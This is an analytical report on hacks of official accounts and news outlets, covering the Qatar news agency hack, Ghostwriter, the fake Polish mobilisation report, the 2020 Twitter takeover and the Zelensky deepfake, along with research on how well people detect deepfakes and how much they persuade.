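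The Government Communications Office also pointed to a spike in visits to QNA's site from the UAE during the hour before the hack. Investigators quoted in The Peninsula described about 45 visits from two places in the UAE immediately after the false news appeared. Visits before the hack would be much harder to explain innocently than visits after it, but both claims come from Qatar, a party to the dispute. The UAE remains the leading suspect, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Qatari website, leading to diplomatic rift* lists it as such, but the case against it rests largely on anonymous officials and Qatar's investigation.

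### Did the hack cause the break with Qatar?

On 5 June, twelve days after the false report, Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar. Saudi Arabia closed its land, sea and air borders. The UAE gave Qatari diplomats 48 hours to leave and other Qataris 14 days. The blockade was still in force more than 600 days later.

The quarrel was much older than the hack, although this sequence makes the hack look like the cause. In March 2014 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain withdrew their ambassadors from Qatar over its foreign policy, and relations took about a year to recover. Saudi Press Agency's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia severs diplomatic and consular relations with Qatar* (2017), the Saudi announcement of the 2017 break, lists grievances going back to 1995, including support for the Muslim Brotherhood and for Iranian-backed groups, but does not mention the emir's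 supposed speech. The four governments also did not restore relations when Qatar published evidence of a hack, or when the Post reported that the UAE was behind it. If the speech had been their main reason, at least some of them would probably have reconsidered.

The Saudi text omits the speech, but the speech may still have influenced the Saudi decision. By 5 June Qatar had been calling the remarks fake for almost two weeks, so a government making a public case had good reason to leave them out. In *UAE supports statements of Kingdom of Bahrain and Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2017), the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs also accused Qatar of violating the statement issued at the Riyadh summit on 21 May, including its position on Iran. The ministry did not say what Qatar had done in the 15 days since the summit, but the false speech is an obvious candidate.

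Qatar's government calls the hack a pretext and part of a smear campaign that it says began with 13 hostile opinion articles in American publications over the preceding six weeks. The Saudi and Emirati governments did not openly cite the speech as their reason for breaking with Qatar, so "pretext" is not quite the right word. The false report was more useful for preparing public opinion, because it gave newspapers and broadcasters almost two weeks of material against Qatar before the break.

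The hack's effect may also have differed from one government to another. If the American officials were right about the UAE, its leaders knew that the speech was fake, so it cannot have changed their minds about Qatar. Leaders elsewhere may have believed it. The hack most likely made the rupture easier to carry out, and perhaps brought it forward, but did not cause it. Confirming this would require records of what the four governments were planning before 24 May.

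### Ghostwriter and the accounts of Polish politicians

In Poland, attackers hijacked the accounts of individual politicians. Researchers at the American security company Mandiant use the name Ghostwriter for a long-running campaign of false stories, many of them aimed at NATO's presence in Poland and the Baltic states. In October 2020, for example, the campaign spread an invented article about NATO preparing for war with Russia, partly through the hijacked accounts of Polish officials, according to SecurityWeek.

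The campaign then turned to domestic politics. Mandiant's *Ghostwriter update* describes five operations between October 2020 and January 2021 in which attackers used Polish officials' social media accounts to discredit the government and deepen political divisions. According to a summary by the security company eScan, two of the operations spread compromising pictures, two made officials appear to insult women activists, and one claimed that a politician from the governing Law and Justice party wanted to leave it.

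The attackers usually began by phishing an email account, which could also give them access to linked social media accounts and any others with the same password, according to VSquare, an investigative journalism site. In June 2021 Poland's Internal Security Agency said that the group behind the attacks had compromised more than 4,350 email and social media accounts, according to Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian-backed hackers target Polish government officials in hack-and-leak operation*. The accounts belonged to current and former officials, reporters and other public figures.

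A politician in this position is hard to help because outsiders can't check whether someone privately wants to leave their party the way they can check whether NATO is going to war. A person who regrets a post might also claim to have been hacked. The same attackers had stolen emails that later appeared on Telegram, which made matters worse. VSquare described how any comment on the emails' authenticity served one side. Calling most of them genuine helped the opposition, while saying that some might have been altered helped the ruling party, which wanted to draw attention away from their contents. The argument over which emails were real was damaging in itself, so the attackers did not need the public to believe every one.

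Investigators disagreed about who was responsible. Cardiff University (2023) notes that Germany blamed Russian military intelligence and the EU blamed the Russian state, while Mandiant concluded that Belarus led the hacking. Poland also blamed Russia. By 2023 nobody had challenged Mandiant's assessment, but the Cardiff researchers still saw serious gaps in what was known about the campaign's scale and who was behind it. Mandiant had said in 2021 that it could not attribute every part of Ghostwriter to one group.

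### The false mobilisation report of May 2024

At 2 p.m. on 31 May 2024, about a week before elections to the European Parliament, a false report appeared on the news service of the Polish Press Agency (PAP), Poland's state-owned news agency. It announced that Poland would begin a partial mobilisation on 1 July, calling up 200,000 people, including civilians with no military background, and sending them all to Ukraine.

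PAP withdrew the report eight minutes later, according to an Associated Press story in the Star Tribune, *Poland says a fake news report on mobilizing 200,000 men*. The same report appeared again at 2:20 and PAP had to withdraw it again, according to Notes from Poland's *Fake Polish Press Agency reports on sending troops to Ukraine* (2024). The agency had deleted the first report before shutting the intruders out. By that evening, its managers said they had found and blocked the weakness the attackers had used, according to Polskie Radio's *Cyberattack on Poland's national Press Agency PAP* (2024).

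This denial seems to have worked. PAP announced at once that its staff had neither written nor sent the report. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the digital affairs minister, called it fake, and Prime Minister Donald Tusk, who had supposedly ordered the mobilisation, described it on X as a hacker attack. Qatar had also reacted within the hour, but Poland had two advantages. Its main audience was Polish citizens and newsrooms, who could hear the correction directly from their own leaders, whereas Qatar had to persuade media in rival states. Reporters could also look for the orders and preparations that a real mobilisation would involve, while only people at the ceremony could say what the emir had said there. No poll shows how many Poles believed the report, so the main evidence that the denial worked is that the story collapsed the same afternoon.

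The Associated Press called the report "unprofessional-looking", and its appearance may have helped editors spot it. A language model could have polished the prose, but PAP would still have noticed a story that its staff had not written. The attackers had had more than two years to learn from the deepfake video of President Zelensky's supposed surrender, but they chose plain text, which subscribers expect from a news agency.

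Gawkowski said that "everything indicates" an attack directed from Russia, and Tusk linked it to the elections. Both spoke within hours of the attack, while the security services were still investigating, so their statements reflect suspicion more than proof. The Russian embassy in Warsaw said it was not aware of the incident, according to VOI's *Russian Cyberattack Hits Polish State News Agency*. Poland later announced a plan to spend 3 billion zloty, about $760 million, on cybersecurity, which Tel Aviv University described as a direct response to the attack.

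### Ghostwriter in 2026

In June 2026 CERT Polska, Poland's national computer security incident response team, warned that Ghostwriter had been targeting the personal Gmail accounts of senior Polish public figures since March. The group had previously concentrated on work accounts and Polish email providers. Security Boulevard's *Belarus-Linked GhostWriter Expands Phishing Campaign to Target Gmail Accounts* (2026) reports that the group also targeted the public figures' relatives and social contacts, and that new phishing sites were appearing almost every day.

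The fake pages collect 2FA codes as well as passwords, according to Odessa Journal. Once inside a mailbox, the attackers look for contacts, confidential documents and linked social media accounts to take over, much as they did in 2020. A ministry can require security keys on its own systems, but it has far less control over an official's private Gmail account and almost none over a spouse's. The pro-Iranian defacements of Instagram accounts in 2026 instead came through Meta's own account recovery.

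## The Twitter takeover of July 2020 and the cryptocurrency hijackings since

On 15 July 2020 a group of teenagers and young men took over some of the best-known accounts on Twitter, including those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Bill Gates, Apple and Uber. They did this by tricking Twitter employees, whose internal tools could open any account on the platform, rather than the account owners. They then used the accounts to ask followers for bitcoin. Biden was running in the US presidential election, which was less than four months away.

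The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises banks, insurers and cryptocurrency companies, conducted the fullest investigation. It does not regulate social media, but the attackers had also hijacked the Twitter accounts of cryptocurrency companies it regulates, and the state's governor ordered it to investigate.

### How the attackers deceived Twitter's staff

The phone calls began on the afternoon of 14 July, according to IT World Canada's account of the DFS's findings. The callers posed as Twitter's IT help desk and offered to fix a problem with the virtual private network, the encrypted connection that employees used to work from home. The offer was believable because Twitter had moved to remote work in March due to the pandemic, and trouble with the connection was common. The callers also knew personal details about the employees they phoned. They sent the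 employees to a fake login page that captured their passwords and 2FA codes.

Some employees were suspicious and reported the calls to Twitter's fraud monitoring team. Four others gave up their login details, according to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*, a summary for New York University's law school (Cooley, 2020). Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that not all of the employees first targeted could use the account tools. The attackers used these employees' access to read about the company's internal processes and learn whom to call next. Twitter's limits on who could use the tools therefore delayed the attackers by about a day.

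The Justice Department puts the deception in "early July", which doesn't quite match the DFS's dates. The DFS subpoenaed records and interviewed witnesses, so its timeline is probably more accurate.

Twitter's support staff used the tools to help customers with their accounts and review content, and more than 1,000 employees had access. The attackers could use the same tools to start a password reset, log in and post. The DFS concluded that Twitter should have added further checks, such as approval by a second employee, to its riskiest tools, according to Duo's *New York Wants Social Media Companies to be Regulated*. That would have made the attack much harder, because the attackers would have needed to control two suitable employees' logins at once. It would also have slowed support for genuine customers. Twitter made a similar tradeoff after the attack, when it cut the number of people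 with access and warned that it would respond more slowly to requests for help. It also replaced its employees' 2FA app with physical security keys.

The DFS also criticised Twitter for having no chief information security officer in the seven months before the attack. It's harder to say how much that mattered. A security chief might have pushed for security keys sooner, but companies that have one also fall for phishing.

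### From rare usernames to Barack Obama's account

The attackers first took over accounts with very short usernames, such as a single word or letter, which early Twitter users had claimed and which collectors will buy for bitcoin. From some of these accounts they posted screenshots of Twitter's internal tool to show off. They then hijacked a cryptocurrency trader's account and sent private messages asking for 0.01 bitcoin, worth about $90, in return for trading information. Next they took over the accounts of cryptocurrency exchanges, and finally those of celebrities and politicians, where they promised followers to double any bitcoin they sent.

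Twitter found that the attackers had targeted 130 accounts, posted from 45, opened the private messages of up to 36 and downloaded the stored data of seven. Several reports on the attack describe all 130 accounts as compromised, which is more than Twitter's figures show. One of the 36 inboxes belonged to an elected official in the Netherlands. Twitter said it had no indication that the attackers had read the messages of any other current or former elected official. It also said that none of the seven accounts whose data was downloaded were verified.

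For a public body, an intruder's access to its private messages could have been more serious than the bitcoin posts the public remembers. Twitter could delete a scam post within minutes, but anyone who had read the messages would still know what was in them.

### What the scam earned

The attackers took 12.86 bitcoin. The DFS valued this at just over $118,000, while heise's *British Twitter fraudster must repay looted Bitcoin* gives about $110,000. The money arrived in 426 transfers, averaging roughly $275 each. About 360 people paid, according to Duo, while the hijacked accounts had many millions of followers.

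The attackers would have received much more if some cryptocurrency exchanges had not refused to send the money. Coinbase blocked about 5,670 transfers worth $1.3 million, Square blocked 358 worth $51,000, and Gemini blocked two worth $1,800. All three acted within 40 minutes of losing their own Twitter accounts, and their customers had sent only about $22,000 by then. Together, they blocked more than eleven times as much as the attackers received. Some of the blocked transfers may have been repeated attempts by the same customers, which would make the sum at risk smaller. Even so, the low takings are a poor measure of how many people believed the posts.

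### How Twitter's response silenced weather warnings

Twitter could not tell at first which accounts the attackers controlled or would take next. It therefore stopped many accounts, including verified accounts that nobody had hijacked, from posting or changing their passwords, and locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed. Most accounts could post again late that evening.

This was a reasonable way to contain the attack, but official bodies were among the users most likely to be verified. HSToday reported that National Weather Service accounts across Missouri and Illinois stopped posting while tornado warnings were in force that evening, as a line of storms crossed the Midwest. The best-documented case is the office in Lincoln, Illinois, which had more than 17,000 followers. *Twitter Hack Response Takes Out Weather Service Account During Tornado Scare*, a report by the local public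 radio station WGLT, found that the office posted no tweets of its own between 4:49 and 7:38 p.m. During that time, people reported tornadoes between two towns in the area it covers.

The office could still retweet, and on advice from its regional headquarters it shared another Weather Service program's messages. Its website and Facebook page also kept working, and neither WGLT nor HSToday reported that the missing tweets harmed anyone. Chris Miller, a meteorologist at the office, told WGLT that the best preparedness plans "do NOT have a single point of failure".

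In July 2020 Twitter used the verification badge to decide whom to restrict, so the accounts that the public had most reason to trust went quiet while unverified accounts, including any impostors, could keep posting. An office can therefore lose its channel in an emergency even if nobody attacks it. A platform could avoid this by exempting emergency services, but it would need to know that the attackers had not already reached their accounts, which Twitter did not know at the time.

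The DFS also faulted Twitter for not publishing real-time updates during the attack, according to Mondaq's *NYDFS Recommends Regulation of Giant Social Media Companies*. Twitter said it had kept people informed through its support account. It published its first long explanation three days after the attack.

### The prosecutions

Investigators found the attackers partly by tracing bitcoin payments, which leave a public record. Just over two weeks after the attack, federal prosecutors charged Mason Sheppard, 19, of Bognor Regis in England, and Nima Fazeli, 22, of Orlando, Florida, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack*. They referred a third suspect to state prosecutors in Tampa because he was a juvenile.

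Graham Ivan Clark, whom the authorities regarded as the leader, was 17 at the time of the Twitter takeover. Axios' *Mastermind behind Twitter cryptocurrency hack sentenced to three years* (2021) reported that he pleaded guilty to all the state charges in March 2021 in exchange for three years in a juvenile facility. He was also to serve three years of probation, which brought the total to the six years that Florida allows for a "youthful offender", according to The Record's *Teenage Twitter hacker pleads guilty, will serve 3 years in prison* (2021). Breaking the terms of probation could bring at least ten years in an adult prison, the same article reported. PC Gamer's *Teenage 'mastermind' who hacked high-profile Twitter accounts is off to the slammer* reported that investigators had seized all the bitcoin Clark received and expected to return it to its owners.

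Joseph James O'Connor, a British citizen, received a five-year prison sentence in June 2023 after Spain extradited him to the United States. In the Twitter attack, he was mainly a customer. He discussed buying access to various accounts, including those of public figures, and agreed to pay $10,000 for one of them. The sentence also covered SIM swaps in 2019 that took about $794,000 from a Manhattan cryptocurrency company, takeovers of TikTok and Snapchat accounts, and the stalking of a minor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*. Its length therefore does not show how courts punish the hijacking of a politician's account.

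In November 2025 British prosecutors obtained an order to seize 42 bitcoin and other cryptocurrency from O'Connor, together worth £4.1 million, Reuters reported. Most of this money probably came from crimes other than the Twitter scam, although news stories linked it to the scam. The 42 bitcoin alone is more than three times what the scam took in, and American investigators had already seized Clark's share.

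### The case for regulating platforms like banks

The DFS published its findings on 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the election. It argued that Twitter, which many people rely on for news, had been "brought to its knees" by unsophisticated criminals, and that nobody outside the company was responsible for checking its security. Phone companies, power suppliers and banks answer to regulators because the public depends on them, and the DFS wanted the largest social media companies to be regulated too.

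The DFS modelled its proposal on the system Congress created for banks after the financial crisis of 2007–08. A council of US regulators decides which financial institutions are "systemically important", meaning that their failure could damage the whole economy, and those institutions face stricter supervision. Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020) explains that the DFS proposed a similar council for social media. The council would choose companies according to their reach and the harm that misuse of their platforms could do to society. An expert agency would then supervise them and run "stress tests" to measure how well they could withstand particular threats.

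Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, expected the rules to be burdensome and thought they would need new legislation. It also pointed out that the DFS had been trying to establish itself as a leader in cybersecurity regulation and would probably want a role in any new system. The DFS was recommending its own rules as the model, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Twitter responded that it had cooperated with the investigation and had given its employees more security training, according to ITPro's *New York finance watchdog says Twitter hack proves social media should be*.

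The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, had published a broader objection before the attack. Its paper *The Perils of Classifying Social Media Platforms as Public Utilities* called public utility regulation "the archenemy of innovation and competition" and warned that treating leading companies as essential could help make them permanent monopolies. This argument is stronger against controls on prices or access than against a requirement to protect administrative tools. The DFS also wanted its rules to apply to only a handful of very large companies, so new competitors would have faced little direct burden.

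Critics can also question the comparison with banks, because a failing bank can bring down others that have lent it money, whereas a security failure at Twitter doesn't spread to Facebook. Amazon made a related argument when it challenged EU rules in court, contending that online marketplaces could not create "systemic" risks as financial institutions do, according to EU Law Analysis (2026). But the danger the DFS described comes from how many people one platform reaches, and doesn't depend on one company's failure causing another's. *Systemically Important Technology*, a later article in the Texas Law Review, took up the idea and proposed a "Technology Stability Oversight Council" for the industry.

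The DFS's evidence for regulation was weaker than it looked. It praised the cryptocurrency companies for blocking transfers quickly, credited its rules for this, and contrasted it with Twitter's failure. But blocking payments to a known address is much easier than making sure that none of several thousand employees believes a convincing caller. The Manhattan company that lost $794,000 in 2019 was also a cryptocurrency business, though the Justice Department did not name it and the DFS may not have supervised it.

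The better argument for outside inspection is that the owner of an official account cannot inspect the platform's internal tools. A government office cannot find out how many employees can reset its password, and it can hardly leave a platform its audience uses. Platforms therefore face little pressure from these customers to spend money on securing the tools, and an outside inspector could add to that pressure. This argument applies whether or not platforms resemble banks, and whether human staff or an AI support agent uses the tools.

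### Hijackings that advertised cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency has remained a common reason to hijack official accounts. The people who took over the SEC's account in 2024 aimed to move the price of Bitcoin, and two cases from October 2026 were ordinary cryptocurrency promotions or scams.

On 2 October hijackers used Microsoft's X account to promote a cryptocurrency named after Clippy, the animated paperclip that once offered help in Microsoft Office (Endicott, 2026, *Clippy is back in the news for a very strange reason*). Microsoft confirmed the unauthorised access, deleted the posts and began an investigation, according to a Chinese news report (中新经纬, 2026, *微软官方X账号被劫持，黑客借Clippy推广加密货币*). Even a company with the expertise to sell security software to governments can lose control of its account on someone else's platform.

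Less than two weeks later, on the evening of 14 October, someone hijacked two X accounts of the Garda Síochána, Ireland's national police. One gives traffic and road safety updates to more than 600,000 followers, and the other has almost 300,000. Cluley (2026) reported in *Irish police force has its Twitter hacked in cryptocurrency scam* that the posts offered followers free cryptocurrency. People who followed the link in the posts risked giving the scammers control of their cryptocurrency wallets and could lose far more than the few hundred dollars that a typical victim sent in 2020.

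The Garda said it was satisfied that nobody had entered its systems and that there was no "loss or impact on any Garda data". Cluley pointed out that an intruder who could post might also have read private messages, which could include sensitive information from members of the public. It is unclear whether the Garda's statement covers those messages, because they are on X's systems. Two days after the hijacking, the force was still working with X to find out how it had happened.

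Cryptocurrency suits scammers because victims anywhere can pay within minutes and usually cannot get the money back. Scammers also don't need to know anything about the account's owner, because the same post works from a police force, a software company or a former president.

Most hijackings of prominent accounts now probably have this purpose, but there seems to be no published count to confirm it. The motives in Cluley's other examples vary. In 2014 a group affiliated with the hacker movement Anonymous took over the Dubai police's accounts and accused the force of spying on people. In 2019 hijackers used the account of London's Metropolitan Police to demand the release of a rapper, and in 2022 someone posted what looked like advertisements aimed at businesses from the Philadelphia police's account.

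### What this means for attackers with political aims

Anyone who can post a cryptocurrency advertisement from a police account can also post a false evacuation order from it. These hijackings did little harm mainly because the hijackers wanted money. The DFS called the 2020 attack "garden-variety fraud", but its main warning was that a "dangerous adversary" could have done much more with the same access. DFS investigators found no malware and no advanced techniques, so a foreign intelligence service could presumably have done what Clark's group did.

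A political attacker would not necessarily have succeeded. A scam can make money even if nearly everybody sees through it, and in 2020 about 360 believers were enough. A false announcement of war or of a candidate's withdrawal has to convince many people, or a few important ones, and keep convincing them after it is denied. The Polish Press Agency's false mobilisation report lasted less than an afternoon. However, exchanges could limit the scam by blocking payments to the attackers' address, and there is no similar way to block a false belief.

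The scarcity of political messages among recent hijackings is also only weak evidence that political attackers lack access. Criminals have a reason to use an account at once, before its owner notices. A government may prefer to wait for an election or a war, when a false message would matter more, or to use the account for spying and never post. Scams have to be public to work, so they are overrepresented in any list of known hijackings. Twitter discovered that the attackers had opened as many as 36 inboxes only because they had also drawn so much attention with their public posts.

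The two groups are not entirely separate. Court records show that some of Clark's associates sold access to accounts. O'Connor was prepared to pay $10,000 for one, which is a small sum for a government. The records do not show that any state bought access in 2020.

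## The false surrender video of President Zelensky

In March 2022, three weeks after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers used hijacked news outlets to tell Ukrainian soldiers to give up. The false message appeared on Ukrainian television, and a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky repeated it online. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered video, image or sound that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not. Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022) suggested that this could be the first time anyone had used a deepfake as a weapon in an armed conflict.

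### The warning and the hack

Ukraine's government had expected such a video. On 2 March its Center for Strategic Communications and Information Security warned on Facebook that Russia might release a fake surrender speech that would be "almost impossible to distinguish from the real ones" (KGW's *Ukraine warns Russia may deploy 'deepfake' of Zelenskyy surrendering*). By the next morning two other agencies had issued similar warnings. The Center for Countering Disinformation asked people to imagine seeing Zelensky surrender on television, and told them that it would not be real (Institute of Mass Information's *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022)). The defence ministry's intelligence agency urged people to disbelieve any such statement because Ukraine would never surrender (Balachuk's *Intelligence* (2022)). Ukrainians who remembered these warnings could therefore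 reject the video because of what it claimed, even if they were not good at spotting fakes.

On 16 March, hackers got into the live broadcast of Ukraine 24, a national television channel, and changed the ticker, the text that scrolls along the bottom of the screen. The new text, supposedly from Zelensky, told Ukrainians to stop fighting and hand over their weapons. It also claimed that he had tried and failed to take the Donbas region and had fled Kyiv, according to the *Russian War Report* (2022) by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Thalen's *Hackers drop deepfake of Zelenskyy ordering troops to surrender* reported that the false surrender video, which ran for about a minute, appeared on the website of the tabloid Segodnya.

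Accounts differ on whether the video also aired on television. KHOU reported that it did, as does a picture caption in the DFRLab report. But the report's main text mentions only the ticker, as does Ukraine 24's own statement, translated in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). Most likely, television viewers saw the surrender message only in the ticker, and the video appeared only online.

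The same day, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared a copy of the video. According to its metadata, the file was created two hours before the upload. Users of VKontakte, a Russian social network, then spread the video and the ticker's claims. Many news reports blamed the Russian government, but in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (2023), the psychologists Twomey, Ching and colleagues wrote that they knew of no significant evidence that the government was involved.

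Zelensky replied with his own video within minutes of Ukraine 24 announcing that hackers had attacked it. He called the fake a childish provocation and said "we don't plan to lay down any arms", according to Connecticut Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022). Meta and YouTube removed the deepfake. Twitter removed copies posted to deceive people but allowed posts that exposed it as fake. Versions of the video still drew hundreds of thousands of views, though some of those views may have been of copies that journalists had labelled as false.

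### What was wrong with the video

The fake Zelensky barely moved, and his face didn't match his body. His lips followed the words fairly well, but viewers noticed that his accent was off and his voice sounded different. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake Zelenskyy video surfaces on compromised websites* (2022) points out that his eyelids snapped shut and open unnaturally about three seconds in. It also notes that he seemed to be making a formal press statement, while the real Zelensky's recent videos had been casual and unrehearsed. The journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh ranked the deepfake "among the worst of all time" (Fortune, 2022).

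### The channel and the content

Someone who came across the surrender message could have believed it because it came from a national broadcaster, which does not normally invent a surrender, or because they could see and hear the president. Either reason can work without the other. The hijackers of the AP's account moved the stock market in 2013 with one line of text, and a convincing recording can spread from an unknown account. As Twomey and colleagues observe, people usually judge information online by its source, and the hack undermined that check.

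The hackers tried to exploit both the authority of a news outlet and the president's face on the same day, but not every audience saw both. Television viewers saw only a written message, backed by the channel's authority. Visitors to Segodnya's site saw the president's face on a familiar news outlet. Telegram and VKontakte users saw his face without the outlet.

The deception failed, but the hackers faced so many obstacles that it's hard to tell which mattered most. The government had warned the public, the video was poor, and the station quickly disowned the message. Zelensky was free, famous and still in control of his own accounts. Malwarebytes thought the video's absence from every official channel almost certainly added to people's scepticism. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune that the deepfake "wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast".

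Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, call the incident a "near miss", largely because of the video's poor quality. This probably gives the video's quality too much weight. The ticker's message also failed, although it was text and had no face or voice to reveal the fake. A better video would have helped the hackers, but the president could still have appeared minutes later to contradict it.

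A target who cannot speak freely is in a much weaker position. In 2021 a video from Myanmar appeared to show a detained former minister saying that he had given cash and gold to Aung San Suu Kyi, the leader the army had overthrown. His face and voice were distorted, so many people thought the video was a deepfake. Wired reported that technical analysis had not settled the question a year later, partly because the video quality was poor and the former minister could not speak as openly as Zelensky.

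The video's timing also made it less convincing, since a surrender would have been easier to believe early in a more successful Russian advance on Kyiv. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military technology, told Wired that a more professional video released in those circumstances could have caused a lot of confusion.

### Doubts about genuine footage

Ukrainians online mocked the video, according to DFRLab, but no survey shows how many people believed it or for how long. In Russia, some commenters guessed that Zelensky had posted the video in desperation and then changed his mind. His denial did not persuade them, much as Qatar's denial in 2017 did not persuade hostile newspapers.

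The best evidence about wider reactions comes from Twomey and colleagues. They collected 4,869 tweets from the first seven months of 2022 that mentioned deepfakes together with Zelensky, Putin or Ukraine. After removing duplicates, bare headlines and other unusable posts, they sorted the remaining 1,231 by theme. People called genuine media fake in 60 cases and correctly identified a deepfake in only 11. Many of the false accusations concerned a real video in which a glitch made Putin's hand seem to pass through a microphone. In 85 cases, people said that deepfakes had weakened their trust in footage from the war.

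These numbers do not measure how common such doubts were among the public. The researchers searched for the word "deepfake", so they found people who already had deepfakes in mind, and they left out tweets in Ukrainian and Russian. There was also far more genuine footage than fake footage, so people had more chances to misjudge it. The study does show that deepfakes gave people a new way to dismiss real evidence.

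In June 2022, the mayors of Berlin, Madrid and Vienna each took a video call from someone posing as Vitali Klitschko, the mayor of Kyiv. Reports soon described the calls as deepfakes. Twomey and colleagues think the pranksters more likely reused clips from an earlier interview with Klitschko or altered only his lips.

The "liar's dividend" is the advantage someone gains by dismissing a real recording as fake. In an experiment by Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), participants saw video evidence of a possible political scandal and then the politician's response. Those who read a false claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership ability higher than those who read an apology. An official who regrets a real statement may therefore be tempted to blame AI, as others might blame a hacker.

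Warnings can raise the same doubts. Clark and Lewandowsky showed some participants a real video of a fictional official confessing to taking a bribe. Those who had first read a general warning that deepfakes exist rated the official's guilt at 1.49 on average, on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), compared with 2.18 among those who had read no warning. Yet the warning did not make them significantly more likely to call the video a deepfake. Ukraine's warnings probably did less damage to trust in Zelensky's other videos because they named a specific false claim, although nobody seems to have tested this.

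### Can people recognise deepfake video?

The flaws in the 2022 Zelensky video are a poor guide to the deepfakes viewers face now. An earlier experiment, *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested 2,215 people on 44 political speeches and found that they detected deepfakes much better than chance, though far from perfectly. Newer studies have produced very different results, partly because they used different videos and asked different questions.

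The test clips that most resemble an official statement come from *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), which used seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 clips of a single person speaking. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips from this collection and two older ones. They recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of those in the two older collections.

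The researchers misleadingly describe 52.6% as barely above chance. The volunteers called only 24% of the real clips fake, so they were more than twice as likely to call a clip fake when it was. Their performance varied greatly between generators. They caught about three-quarters of the clips from xAI's Grok Imagine but only 25.2% of those that the open model LTX 2.3 had made from the first frame of a real video. They called real clips fake almost exactly as often, so they could not tell these LTX clips from real ones.

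Putting both kinds of answer side by side also makes other studies easier to compare. *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) found that people made more mistakes judging deepfakes than real videos but were equally confident about both. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested scenes from film, history and nature. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, told participants that the study was about how people form opinions, and mentioned deepfakes only after the video had ended.

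| Study | Viewers | Fakes that viewers called fake | Real videos that viewers called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | 195 | 72% | 21% |
| Shykula and colleagues, all seven generators | About 118 | 53% | 24% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, clips generated from text | 87 | 43% | 36% |
| Amacher and colleagues | 632 | 16% | About 22% |

The last figure is calculated from the study's overall results, assuming that half of the participants saw a real video. If so, participants were slightly more likely to call a video fake when it was real than when it was fake. The 16% figure is low partly because participants were generally reluctant to say "deepfake", and they could also answer "unsure". But this study comes closest to everyday life, where people aren't told about a test before they watch a video.

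None of these experiments fully reproduces a fake speech by a wartime president. Silent clips lack the voice and accent that exposed the false Zelensky, and few participants will have known the speakers as well as Ukrainians know their president. But participants could replay the silent clips up to ten times, while someone who sees an alarming message on a phone may watch it only once.

Software cannot yet reliably detect deepfakes. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors on a scale where 50 is equivalent to guessing and 100 means perfect separation of real from fake. The best scored 69.7 on the new clips, and several scored close to 50. The detectors had been trained on an old collection of altered faces. When the researchers retrained one on clips from a single newer generator, it scored above 93 on clips from three of the four commercial systems. Training on clips from a different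 generator brought almost no improvement, so a platform that relies on detectors would have to keep updating them.

Restrictions on commercial video generators may offer some protection. The researchers did not use these generators to make clips of official statements because the service they accessed them through did not allow it. They made those clips with open models instead, which anyone with suitable hardware can run.

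### Does video persuade more than text?

A deepfake can fool someone without being more persuasive than an ordinary lie. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison, but the experiment dates from autumn 2020 and used the deepfakes of that time. Participants saw a simulated Facebook feed containing an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren, presented as video, audio or text. The scandal deceived 42% of those who saw the video, 44% who heard the audio and 42% who read the text, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*.

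In a second task, the 5,724 participants tried to tell deepfakes from real news clips. They did best with a deepfake of Donald Trump announcing his resignation, which 89% recognised, and worst with one of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about tax, which 21% recognised. A president's surrender is much more like the resignation. People examine startling claims more closely, which may have helped expose the false Zelensky video as much as the eyelids did. But a surrender may no longer seem startling in a war that is going badly.

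More recent work suggests that video may have an advantage. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, describes an experiment by Gillian Murphy and colleagues with 443 people in Ireland. An undergraduate used publicly available tools to make fake stories about two politicians. After reading a story as text, 6% of participants falsely remembered the event, compared with 14% after hearing or watching it and 25% after watching a better video made with a paid service. The effect on voting intentions was inconsistent. The better video made people less willing to vote for one politician, but an audio version had a larger effect, and none of the fakes changed people's willingness to vote for the other.

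In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies published up to April 2024 and could not conclude that deepfakes were uniquely persuasive. Many of the experiments had not compared the deepfake with anything else, such as the same false claim in writing. Amacher and colleagues, who also had no text comparison, found no significant difference between real and AI-generated videos in how much people changed their minds about a fictional housing measure. However, they counted movement in either direction, so a video's measured influence included people it pushed towards the opposite view.

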